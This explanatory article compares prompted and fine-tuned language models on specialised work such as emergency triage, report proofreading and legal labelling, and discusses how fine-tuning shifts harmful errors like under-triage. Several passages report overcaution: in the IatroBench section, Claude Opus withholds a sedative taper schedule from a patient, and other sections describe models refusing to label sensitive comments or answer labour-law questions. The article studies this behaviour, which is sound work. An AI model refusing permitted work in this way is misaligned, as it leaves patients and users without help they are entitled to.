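# Prompted and fine-tuned language models on specialised tasks, and when fine-tuning reduces harmful errors

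## What are zero-shot use and fine-tuning, and what makes an error harmful?

A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of writing to continue text. People use these models for specialised work such as sorting emergency patients, checking contracts or classifying aviation incident reports. The two main ways to fit a model to such a task are zero-shot use and fine-tuning. In zero-shot use, a user describes the task in words and leaves the model unchanged. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on examples of the task.

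Choosing between zero-shot use and fine-tuning raises three questions: which approach is more accurate, which makes fewer errors that could seriously hurt someone, and how to tell, given that the errors that matter most are often rare. The first two can have different answers, because a model may make fewer errors in total but more of the dangerous ones.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

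Suppose a text describes a patient and ends with "Triage level:". The model might give the token "2" a probability of 0.6 and the token "3" a probability of 0.3, with the rest spread over other tokens. Changing the prompt shifts these probabilities because the model reads different text, while fine-tuning shifts them by changing the model's weights.

### The running example: the Emergency Severity Index

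Emergency departments cannot see everyone at once, so a nurse rates how urgently each patient needs care. Most American departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out the rules and illustrates them with short cases.

| Level | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
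| 1 | Needs a lifesaving intervention now | Severe allergic reaction (anaphylaxis) |
| 2 | High risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress | Chemotherapy patient with a fever |
| 3 | Stable, will need two or more kinds of resource | 22-year-old with pain in the lower right abdomen |
| 4 | Stable, will need one kind of resource | Healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat |
| 5 | Stable, will need none | 42-year-old who lost an inhaler and wants a new prescription |

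The nurse counts resources by kind, so a blood test and a urine test count as one (laboratory work), while a blood test and an X-ray count as two. As a last check, if a patient about to be assigned level 3, 4 or 5 has a fast pulse, fast breathing or low blood oxygen, the nurse reconsiders and may move the patient up to level 2.

### Prompting

A zero-shot prompt for this task could read:

> Assign this emergency patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent) on the Emergency Severity Index. Answer with the number only. Patient: aged 57, cough for several days, temperature 38.5 °C, 26 breaths a minute, heart rate 100, oxygen saturation 90%.

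The patient is one of the handbook's cases, and the right answer is 2. The patient seems at first to have a chest infection, but the low oxygen and fast breathing make the case more urgent. The description and the answer together form a test case. The tester gives the model only the description, then compares its answer with the right one.

The user can add to the prompt without changing the model's weights. They can add rules, such as one saying that an oxygen saturation under 92% means considering level 2. They can also add worked examples, such as the sore throat rated 4 and the lost inhaler rated 5, which makes the prompt few-shot instead of zero-shot. These terms became common with the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), where few-shot meant as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation,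 GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. The term "prompted model" covers all of these uses, provided the model hasn't been trained on the task.

A model used zero-shot has still had general training. For most models in use today, this includes preference training, in which developers adjust the weights towards answers that human raters prefer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that this step particularly improves a model's ability to follow a bare instruction. A comparison between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one is therefore usually between general training alone and general training plus some training on the task.

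### Fine-tuning and the cross-entropy loss

Supervised fine-tuning needs training pairs, each an input with the output the model should give. One such pair is the description of the 22-year-old with abdominal pain and the target "3". *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used 245 pairs from the ESI handbook and 117,247 from the records of a children's hospital. For the hospital pairs, a model condensed each record into a short description, and the target was the level the triage nurse gave.

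Training then searches for weights that make the targets more probable. The quantity it lowers is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the input, y for the target text and y_t for the t-th token of y. The loss is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each correct token, across all targets, with the sign reversed. If the model gives the correct level a probability of 0.9, the loss on that token is about 0.1. At 0.5 it is 0.7, and at 0.05 it is 3.0. The training software works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this over many batches of pairs.

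This formula includes only the probability of the correct token, so by default it doesn't reflect how dangerous an error is. Suppose a patient's correct level is 2 and a model gives "2" a probability of 0.6. Unless the developer adds weights for particular mistakes, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.4 is on level 1, which would take up a hospital bed unnecessarily, or on level 5, which could lead to the patient's death.

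### LoRA

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and it leaves the developer with a full-sized copy for each task. The common cheaper method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers (matrices). LoRA freezes such a matrix, W₀, and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

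If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small. Training changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model initially behaves as it did after its general training.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable values as the rank, r, times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions, and uses a rank of 8. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. With r = 8, A and B together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, at rank 4, and the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Aljohani and colleagues used a variant, QLoRA, which also stores the frozen weights at lower precision.

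LoRA restricts how the weights can change. It uses the same training pairs and loss, so it does not by itself make training treat dangerous mistakes differently from minor ones.

### Harmful errors

A harmful error is a wrong or missing output that could cause serious harm if someone acted on it. The definition includes "could" because nearly all studies judge only the answers, without following any patients. Severity is how bad the harm would be. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), specialists used the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity to rate thousands of possible medical actions, covering both the harm of taking a wrong action and the harm of leaving out a right one.

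Errors can be omissions, where an answer leaves out something necessary, or commissions, where it recommends something wrong. Omissions are easy to overlook because every sentence of the answer may be true. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical search-based tools, mostly in May and June 2026. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, and more than 80% of those errors were omissions. By comparison, doing nothing carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

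The more serious error in triage is under-triage, which means rating a patient as less urgent than they are. The patient then gets worse while waiting. Over-triage, rating a patient as more urgent than they are, is less dangerous for that patient but uses beds and staff that others need. Outside medicine, the general term for under-triage is a dangerous downgrade, which means rating any hazard as less serious than it is.

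### Equal accuracy, unequal danger

A confusion matrix is a table that compares a model's answers with the correct ones. In the invented example below, two models each rate the same 100 patients, all of whom belong at level 2, 3 or 4.

| Right level | A rates 2 | A rates 3 | A rates 4 | B rates 2 | B rates 3 | B rates 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (20 patients) | 19 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
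| 3 (60 patients) | 13 | 46 | 1 | 1 | 54 | 5 |
| 4 (20 patients) | 0 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Both models triage 80 of 100 patients correctly, so their accuracy is the same. Model A under-triages 2 patients and over-triages 18, while Model B under-triages 17 and over-triages 3. Model B sends 12 of the 20 high-risk patients to a slower queue.

Nurses, like model A, over-triage more often than they under-triage. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) compared the ratings from 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments with the care each patient turned out to need. They classed 28.9% of visits as over-triaged and 3.3%, or about 176,000, as under-triaged. Nurses using the index identified only 66% of critically ill patients.

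Real models can also make fewer errors overall but more of the harmful ones. Aljohani and colleagues compared a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a prompted GPT-4o; both models date from 2024. On about 350 children's records, the fine-tuned model disagreed with the nurse's triage level in 25.85% of cases and GPT-4o in 56.98%. But the fine-tuned model more often rated children less urgent when nurses had put them at level 2. These errors made up 6.25% of all its cases, against 2.28% for GPT-4o, or roughly 22 children against 8. GPT-4o made fewer of them because it over-triaged half of all the children.

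Fine-tuning still helped the small model, which was at 11.36% on the same measure beforehand. Whether it reduced dangerous errors therefore depends on what the fine-tuned model is compared with. The reference levels are also questionable, since physicians who rechecked the first 100 cases agreed with the nurse in 74. One of the paper's captions defines a "significant" error as a miss of two levels or more, which differs from the formula in the paper's text. The definition given here follows the formula.

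### Macro-F1 and AUROC

Many studies report two other figures alongside accuracy. The first, F1, combines precision and recall. For level 2, precision is the share of patients the model assigns to level 2 who truly belong there, and recall is the share of true level-2 patients that the model finds. Model A has a precision of 59% (19 of 32) and a recall of 95% (19 of 20), while model B has a precision of 89% and a recall of 40%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either is low. It is 0.73 for A and 0.55 for B.

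Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so every class counts equally, however few cases it has. This matters in triage because some levels are much more common than others. In the Californian data, 61.4% of visits were at level 3 and 0.6% at level 1. A model that never assigned level 1 could still be 99.4% accurate, but its macro-F1 could not exceed 0.8 because one of the five F1 scores would be zero.

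Macro-F1 therefore shows when a model neglects a class. It is much less useful for showing the direction of the model's mistakes, because F1 gives a missed emergency and a false alarm the same weight. Model A scores 0.80 and Model B scores 0.74, a modest gap given that A under-triages 2 patients and B under-triages 17.

AUROC applies to yes-or-no questions where the model gives a score, such as the probability that a patient belongs at level 1 or 2. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. If two urgent patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-urgent patients score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the urgent patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one urgent and one non-urgent patient, so the AUROC is 83%. AUROC measures only the ranking. The number of urgent patients a hospital would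 miss also depends on the decision threshold, the probability above which the system raises an alarm.

### Harmful errors and harmful compliance

A harmful error occurs when a user asks a legitimate question and gets an answer that could injure someone. Research on AI "safety" often measures harmful compliance instead, where the user wants the harmful output and the model fulfils a request it should have refused, such as one for instructions for making a poison. Wu and colleagues note that earlier medical safety work included both kinds of test, some with openly dangerous prompts and some with expert review of mistakes.

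One kind of failure can become less common while the other becomes more common. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on harmful compliance but would be useless at triage, where each refusal is an omission. Training on triage pairs has the opposite problem, because none of the pairs shows the model when to refuse. A claim that a method made a model "safer" means little until the reader knows which kind of failure the paper measured.

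*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) looked for a less extreme version of the refusing model. In one scenario, a patient has ten days' supply left of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. No doctor will prescribe more, and the patient asks for a schedule to taper off. Claude Opus declined to give one in all five graded replies, though it warned against stopping abruptly and suggested ways to get a bridging prescription. When the request came from a psychiatrist, it gave a schedule all five times. Over the whole benchmark, Claude Opus averaged 0.16 for harm by commission, on a scale up to 3, and 0.79 for harm by omission, on a scale up to 4, so it would have looked close to harmless on a test that measured only commission.

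The size of the effect is uncertain. One physician wrote all the scenarios and designed them so that caution would conflict with helpfulness. The taper case is debatable because, according to the benchmark's own reference answer, ten days is too short for a safe full taper. The grading is even less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the replies used for these averages, including its own, and a second AI judge found no omission harm in 86.6% of the replies that Opus had marked as having it. Gringras also tested whether models with more safety training withhold more from patients than from doctors, but he found no support for this and had only five models to compare.

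## Which is more accurate on specialised tasks, a prompted general model or a fine-tuned one?

In most published comparisons, fine-tuned models are more accurate at sorting text into categories that somebody else defined, and at predicting outcomes that the text doesn't state. On questions that mostly need medical knowledge, large prompted models come close to specialist ones and sometimes beat them. Changing any one of the prompt, the models compared or the source of the test cases can change which model is more accurate.

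### Labelling text

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, ran one of the broadest comparisons. They collected 46 test sets from published papers, on subjects from court judgments to essay marking, and gave them to Jev, a commercial decision model that answers multiple-choice questions with a probability for each option. Jev received each paper's label definitions but no examples. It matched or beat the paper's method on 12 of the 46 test sets. These included all 8 where the paper's method had not been trained on the task's labels, but only 4 of the 38 where it had. Decision models from three other companies showed much the same pattern.

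Jev did well on tasks where a label's name is enough to tell you how to apply it. It sorted 79.0% of scientific papers correctly into 53 subjects, against 70.2% for the original method. It did much worse than the trained method at marking student essays. Its agreement with the human markers was 20.6 on a scale where 100 is perfect, against 69.1 for the trained method.

Šuppa and Kopčan's main explanation is that annotators follow conventions that the label doesn't mention. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. The researchers attributed 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls to such conventions, though a language model drafted these judgements and one author checked them. Stating the conventions in the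 prompts raised scores by 2.5 points. A full automatic rewrite of the questions raised them by 14.4 points, so unstated conventions probably explain only part of the shortfall.

They also tested how much 500 labelled examples helped on 13 of the tasks. Software used the examples to rewrite Jev's questions and correct its probabilities, which closed a median of 72% of the gap to the trained method. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with LoRA on the same examples closed 97%. A team with labelled data can therefore use it to improve a prompted model without training anything large.

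*Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* (Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of fine-tuning more directly, because it tested the same models before and after. It measured how well 11 open models detected mentions of 109 concepts, such as guilt or suicidal thoughts, in Spanish-language notes from a Colombian psychiatric hospital. Two clinicians had marked up the notes. The few-shot prompts included up to five example phrases for the concept, and fine-tuning used 1,477 documents. The table gives macro-F1 on 358 other documents for five of the models, none newer than January 2025.

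| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-small (24 billion weights) | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Aya-8B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 |

The models' performance differed widely before fine-tuning but was similar afterwards, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama doing slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter one. Most of the mistakes before fine-tuning were false alarms. Aya-8B found 89% of the true mentions, but only 13% of the mentions it reported were real. After fine-tuning, 88% of the mentions it reported were real, but it found only 82% of the true ones.

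Frydman-Gani and colleagues also tested an older system built from hand-written text patterns. It scored 0.85 on the 88 concepts it covered, higher than every prompted model. Several fine-tuned models scored slightly higher, but the patterns were still better for concepts that doctors write in only two or three ways, such as cocaine use. So for some labelling jobs, neither a prompted nor a fine-tuned language model is clearly worth the effort.

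Legal work has produced similar results. *Lawma* introduced a benchmark of 260 legal classification tasks and found that small, lightly fine-tuned models did much better than GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading commercial models of early 2025. *LAMUS* (2026) tested models on classifying sentences from American court opinions by their role in the legal argument. Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B classified 85.3% correctly. Zero-shot prompting reached about 67%, only about five points better than always choosing the most common class. Adding a fixed set of worked examples to the prompt did not help.

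The gap is also large in content moderation. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 650,000 examples from 36 hate-speech datasets. The fine-tuned model averaged 70.3 over 17 test tasks, against 55.3 for a prompted GPT-5-mini. But GPT-5-mini scored higher on three of the tasks. On one of them, deciding whether a post is hateful, it led by 66.8 to 56.8, even though the fine-tuned model had trained on thousands of examples from the same dataset.

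### Finding errors in medical reports

Checking a report for mistakes is a labelling task whose labels are types of error. For *From zero-shot to fine-tuning*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,500 correct ultrasound reports from three Chinese hospitals. Three experienced radiologists inserted one or two errors into 70% of them. The errors were of six types: omission, redundancy, wrong units or numbers, spelling, faulty logic, and orientation (left for right, for example). The researchers used 1,050 reports to fine-tune seven open models and kept 300 for testing. They also tested nine proprietary models from 2024 and 2025, first zero-shot and then with seven example reports in the prompt.

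The best fine-tuned model, Qwen3-14B, had a macro-F1 of 0.739. The best prompted model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.656 with no examples in the prompt and 0.727 with seven. The remaining gap of 0.012 is well within the margin of error, since the 95% intervals run from about 0.69 to 0.79 for Qwen and 0.69 to 0.77 for Gemini with examples. Two senior radiologists scored 0.764 and 0.675 on the same reports. The weakest of the seven fine-tuned models, DeepSeek-7B, scored only 0.330, so fine-tuning did not guarantee a good result.

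The paper's abstract leads with an accuracy of 0.931 for Qwen3-14B. This figure counts each of the six error types in each report as a separate yes-or-no answer, and the correct answer is usually "no". A program that never reported an error would score about 0.855, judging by the number of errors the radiologists inserted. Zero-shot GPT-4o scored 0.839.

Lai and colleagues then used 300 further reports with errors that had arisen in ordinary work, and here the order reversed.

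| Model | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 0.739 | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, few-shot | 0.727 | 0.784 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | 0.656 | 0.734 |

Gemini was now ahead even without examples. Qwen may have learned the habits of particular radiologists as well as the task, because the same three wrote the errors in both the training reports and the first test. That can't be the whole explanation, because another fine-tuned model, Baichuan2-13B, improved from 0.608 to 0.728 on the natural errors. A hospital that used the first test to choose between Qwen and Gemini would have picked the model that did worse on natural errors.

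The fine-tuned Qwen was also weakest at spotting omissions in the reports, with an F1 of 0.418 against 0.642 for few-shot Gemini, but it was far ahead on redundancy (0.920 against 0.764). The macro-F1 counts both equally, although a missing description of a lesion can mislead the next doctor, while redundant text is mostly a nuisance.

An earlier study, published by Yifan Peng and colleagues in 2025, tested how well language models find errors in chest X-ray reports. It is described in *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3-70B's macro-F1 from 0.538 to 0.780, while a prompted GPT-4 (November 2023 version) scored 0.683. GPT-4 also generated all the errors in the test reports, so the scores measure how well each model finds errors generated by a language model.

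Peng's team then ran GPT-4 and the fine-tuned Llama on 55,339 real reports, and the two models agreed on an error in 606. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of those. Both confirmed the error in 99, and at least one did in 163. Because they reviewed only reports that both models had flagged, this check can't show which model was better or how many errors both missed.

### Predicting outcomes the text does not state

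In all the tasks so far, a careful reader who knew the rules could find the answer in the text. Hospitals also want to predict things the record doesn't state, such as whether a patient will be back within 30 days of going home.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, built Lang1, a model for hospital operations. They trained it from scratch on web text and 80 billion tokens of records from NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, and then fine-tuned it on five tasks: predicting readmission, death in hospital, length of stay and insurance claim denial, and coding a patient's other illnesses. The test records came from 2024, later than all the training data.

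| Model | Trained on hospital records | Fine-tuned on the tasks | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | No | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (671 billion weights) | No | No | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | No | Yes | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama (70 billion) | No | Yes, with LoRA | 80.5% |
| Lang1-1B (1 billion) | Yes | Yes | 85.2% |

Lang1 scored 12.7 points higher than DeepSeek R1, but it had been trained on hospital records as well as fine-tuned. Llama 3.2, which is about the same size and had the same kind of fine-tuning but no training on hospital records, only matched the prompted DeepSeek, so a hospital that fine-tunes an ordinary small model shouldn't expect Lang1's score.

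Lang1 still needed fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues tested it at intervals during pretraining on millions of the hospital's notes. Its reading comprehension improved steadily, but its zero-shot performance on the hospital tasks, such as predicting readmission, stayed close to random guessing.

Instructions can't easily fill this gap, because a prompt can contain only what its author knows and can put into words. A doctor can write that low blood oxygen raises a patient's risk, but nobody can write down how hundreds of details in a discharge note together change the odds of a return to this particular hospital. Those odds may also depend on how soon its patients get a follow-up appointment. That pattern exists only in the hospital's past records, which a general model wasn't trained on.

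Worked examples carry too little information to replace those records. Suppose that 20% of patients who go home on a Friday return within 30 days, against 15% of other patients. In a sample of n patients from each group, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move it, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{n} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{n}}$$

For the 5-point difference to be twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously, n has to be 460. So it takes about 920 records to see this one weak pattern clearly, and a few-shot prompt might hold ten. Jiang and colleagues had up to 362,259 labelled notes for readmission, enough to learn many such patterns at once. If the hospital had already found the Friday effect, it could state it in the prompt, but it couldn't do this for patterns nobody has found.

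Predicting death in hospital was the exception among the five tasks. DeepSeek R1 scored 94.2% on it zero-shot, only 1.7 points below Lang1, but between 60.4% and 71.1% on the other four. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the signs of approaching death appear throughout the published medical literature, so a general model has already been trained on them.

In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable view of prompting. They used public research databases of hospital records to compare zero-shot models with fine-tuned versions of BERT, a much smaller type of language model from 2018. When predicting death from notes written in the first 24 hours, DeepSeek R1 had an AUROC of 90.8% and GPT-5 89.8%, compared with 88.0% for GatorTron, the best of the fine-tuned BERT-style models. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding on mortality.

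The two studies' findings on readmission conflict. Zhu and colleagues report 87.6% for o3-mini-high and 86.3% for GPT-5, both zero-shot from discharge summaries, far above the 71.1% that DeepSeek R1 reached at best in New York. The hospitals, notes and prompted models all differed, so we can't tell from the papers alone why the results differ. There are two reasons to be cautious about the higher figures. GPT-5's score fell to 73.8% when it received the patient's measurements and test results along with the notes, which is odd if it was forecasting from the patient's condition. Five clinicians also rated the best model's reasoning on this task at only 2.8 out of 5 for accuracy and safety.

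When the data were tables of measurements instead of notes, Zhu and colleagues found that trained models were clearly more accurate than prompted ones if there was enough training data. AdaCare, a conventional neural network for hospital data, predicted death with an AUROC of 94.3% after training on the full dataset, compared with 81.3% for zero-shot GPT-5. With only ten training cases, AdaCare's AUROC dropped to 80.0%, while GPT-4o reached 86.0% with a carefully written prompt and examples. Prompting is therefore a sensible choice for a new or rare disease with few past cases.

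### Knowledge and reasoning

The case for prompting is strongest on questions whose answers are already in books and papers. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) tested GPT-4 with a prompting method called Medprompt. GPT-4 beat Med-PaLM 2, Google's specialist medical model, and had the best results at the time on all nine datasets of a standard medical collection. Many researchers had assumed that a general model would need extra medical training to match a specialist one. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4 made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist system and was the first to score above 90%.

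The follow-up paper *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes Medprompt's three parts. For each new question, software finds similar questions with known answers and adds them to the prompt as examples. These examples include step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 itself wrote. The model then answers the question several times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and the software combines the answers. Medprompt doesn't change the model's weights, but it needs a stock of answered questions, so it doesn't show that a plain zero-shot prompt beats specialist training.

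Newer results in medicine show no clear advantage for either kind of model. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, gave four models the records of 184 intensive-care patients and compared each model's first diagnosis with the consensus of three senior doctors. Qiyuan 3.0.1, a specialist intensive-care model, was right for 64.1% of patients, and GPT-5.1, a general model from November 2025, was right for 59.2%. The nine-patient difference was not statistically significant. However, the study was designed to detect the 18-point gap suggested by a 30-patient pilot, so the specialist could still have a small real advantage.

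Qiyuan beat Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, which scored 51.6%. Specialist training may have made up for Qiyuan's smaller size without taking it clearly past the leading general models. In their prediction tasks, Zhu and colleagues likewise found that language models with extra medical training had no advantage over general ones. Several of the medical models could not keep to the answer format.

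A specialist model can also fall behind as general models improve. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) compared models on twelve labour-law tasks, including knowledge tests and classification. A new model trained for labour law averaged 0.68, the strongest general models averaged 0.61, and the best of the earlier legal models averaged 0.29. A firm still using one of those earlier models would now do better by prompting a strong general model.

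### How many labelled examples fine-tuning needs

Ojemann, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers*, measured how many training notes fine-tuning needs to overtake prompting. The models had to decide from a clinic note whether a patient with epilepsy had been seizure-free since the last visit or for the past year, whichever was shorter. The researchers compared a prompted Llama 2 13B, released in 2023, with a medical version of BERT that they fine-tuned on between 70 and 700 notes.

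The fine-tuned model was less accurate than the prompted one when trained on 140 notes or fewer, and it wasn't significantly better until it was trained on 420. When trained on all 700, it was right 84% of the time, compared with about 75% for Llama 2 with its best prompt.

The figure of 420 is specific to that pair of models. It would be higher with a stronger prompted model, because the fine-tuned model would have to match a better score, and lower with a stronger model to fine-tune. *Lawma* reports that a few dozen to a few hundred examples are usually enough in legal classification, and Šuppa and Kopčan found that LoRA with 500 examples did almost as well as methods that used whole training sets. Predicting outcomes takes more data because the patterns are weaker, but Jiang and colleagues found that earlier training on hospital notes reduced the number of labels a model needed. With 100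 labelled notes, Lang1 scored 17.9 points higher than a similar-sized model trained on published biomedical text.

### Comparisons with models from 2026

Few comparisons include prompted models from 2026, and most of those that do are about labelling ordinary text. The newest prompted model in the hospital studies is GPT-5.1.

In the available results, newer prompted models still label less accurately than fine-tuned ones. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) tested whether models can tell when a user's question is too ambiguous to answer without asking for more detail. A fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, was right 90.1% of the time. The best prompted model, GPT-4o from 2024, scored 10.7 points lower. The much newer GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-4o because it treated too many clear questions as ambiguous. The small Granite-4.1-3B also did better after fine-tuning than when prompted, so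 model size can't explain the whole difference.

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compares prompted and fine-tuned models at classifying reports on armed conflict. Gemini 3 Flash, the best prompted model, was 65.9% accurate on a sample of 2,000 reports, and the weakest fine-tuned model was 72.9% accurate.

A larger or more capable model can be a worse labeller. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on Reddit comments responding to misinformation, and the task included classifying whether the writer believed the claim. With the same general labels, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a macro-F1 of 0.50 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.42. Sonnet refused to label some comments on sensitive subjects and was especially poor at recognising belief. Labels worded around the particular claim partly corrected the problem.

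In one small study, by contrast, a prompted model scored slightly higher than one trained for the task. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) tested two models zero-shot, one of them Claude Sonnet 5, on identifying posts from a Reddit forum about anxiety. The better of the two had an F1 of 0.846, compared with 0.831 for a small BERT-style model trained for the task.

### How comparisons mislead

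A poor prompt can make fine-tuning look better than it is. Ojemann and colleagues tried four prompts on the same 300 notes, and Llama 2's accuracy ranged from 50% to 74%. The best prompt gave the date of the note in a separate message, which helped the model work out how long ago a seizure had happened. The fine-tuned model led Llama 2 by 10 points with that prompt, but by 34 with the one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. More elaborate prompts aren't reliably better. Adding eight worked examples to the best prompt lowered accuracy to 61%. In *ClinicRealm*, examples raised GPT-4o's AUROC for predicting death from 76.2% to 86.0%, but on another task GPT-5 did worse with the optimised prompt than with the basic one.

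Many studies also change the model and the method at the same time. Lai and colleagues compared small fine-tuned models with large prompted ones, but didn't test any of the small models before fine-tuning. Their results can help a hospital choose between the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B and Gemini, but can't show how much of Qwen's score came from fine-tuning. The psychiatric and chest X-ray studies can show the effect of fine-tuning, since each tested the same model prompted and fine-tuned. Even in these studies, the set-up can differ in other ways. Frydman-Gani and colleagues asked the prompted models about one concept at a time, whereas the fine-tuned ones listed every concept in a document at once.

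The age of the models can favour either side. Ojemann and colleagues used Llama 2, which is now several generations old, so their result probably understates what prompting can do. In *ClinicRealm*, the fine-tuned models were older. Zhu and colleagues showed that GPT-5 beats a fine-tuned BERT on hospital notes, but this leaves open how GPT-5 would compare with a recent large model fine-tuned in the same way. In their tests, smaller language models such as Qwen2.5-7B generally improved with training.

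Some of the prompted models' errors come from not following the required answer format. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) required each answer to use one of 51 exact category names. GPT-5 sometimes made up a name, which was marked wrong even where the meaning may have been close. Software that allows only names from the list would prevent such errors without training. Refusals also lower scores. On some of the labour-law tasks, many of the smaller models refused to answer between 25% and 75% of the questions.

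The most serious problem is testing on cases from the same source as the training cases, because a fine-tuned model can score well by learning the quirks of that source. In the security study, the fine-tuned model led the prompted ones by 15 to 20 points on the main benchmark but by only 7.4 points on real documents from elsewhere. In the seizure study, all the training notes came from epilepsy specialists. On notes by other neurologists, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 67%, below Llama 2's 76%.

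Huynh and Pham found one such quirk in their data. The word "anxiety" or a variant of it appeared in 69.3% of the posts from the anxiety forum, so a model could do well by looking for that word. When they deleted it and the names of the other conditions, the LoRA fine-tuned model lost 25.4 points, the most of any model they tested, while a prompted frontier model lost 8.6. A screening tool is most useful for people who haven't yet named their condition, and the original test was weak evidence of how well the fine-tuned model would find them.

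## How does fine-tuning change which errors a model makes?

Fine-tuning mainly removes errors on types of cases that are common in the training data. Errors on rare types can persist or increase. One reason is that the training loss is an average, so common cases dominate it. Another is that software usually outputs the model's most probable answer, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do.

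### Why rare cases have little influence on training

A tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, can kill within hours, but a triage note may mention only back pain. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 100,000 triage notes, and 100 of them (0.1%) are cases of this kind. If we sort the notes into types, the average loss is a sum over the types:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_g \pi_g R_g(\theta)$$

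Here π_g is the share of notes of type g, and R_g is the average loss on that type. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* to study models that work well on average but fail on a particular group.

Suppose the loss is 0.30 on ordinary notes and 3.0 on torn aortas, where the model gives the right level a probability of about 5%. The average over all notes is

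$$0.999 \times 0.30 + 0.001 \times 3.0 = 0.3027$$

If the model learned to rate every torn aorta correctly, the average loss would fall by 1%, to 0.2997. Lowering the loss on ordinary notes from 0.30 to 0.29 would reduce the average more than three times as much, but might not change any triage decisions.

A large model can often make both improvements, but most training steps contribute to the second. With batches of 32 notes, only about one batch in 32 includes a patient with a torn aorta. Many of the other batches include patients with ordinary back pain, and each of those batches makes the model slightly more likely to rate back pain as less urgent.

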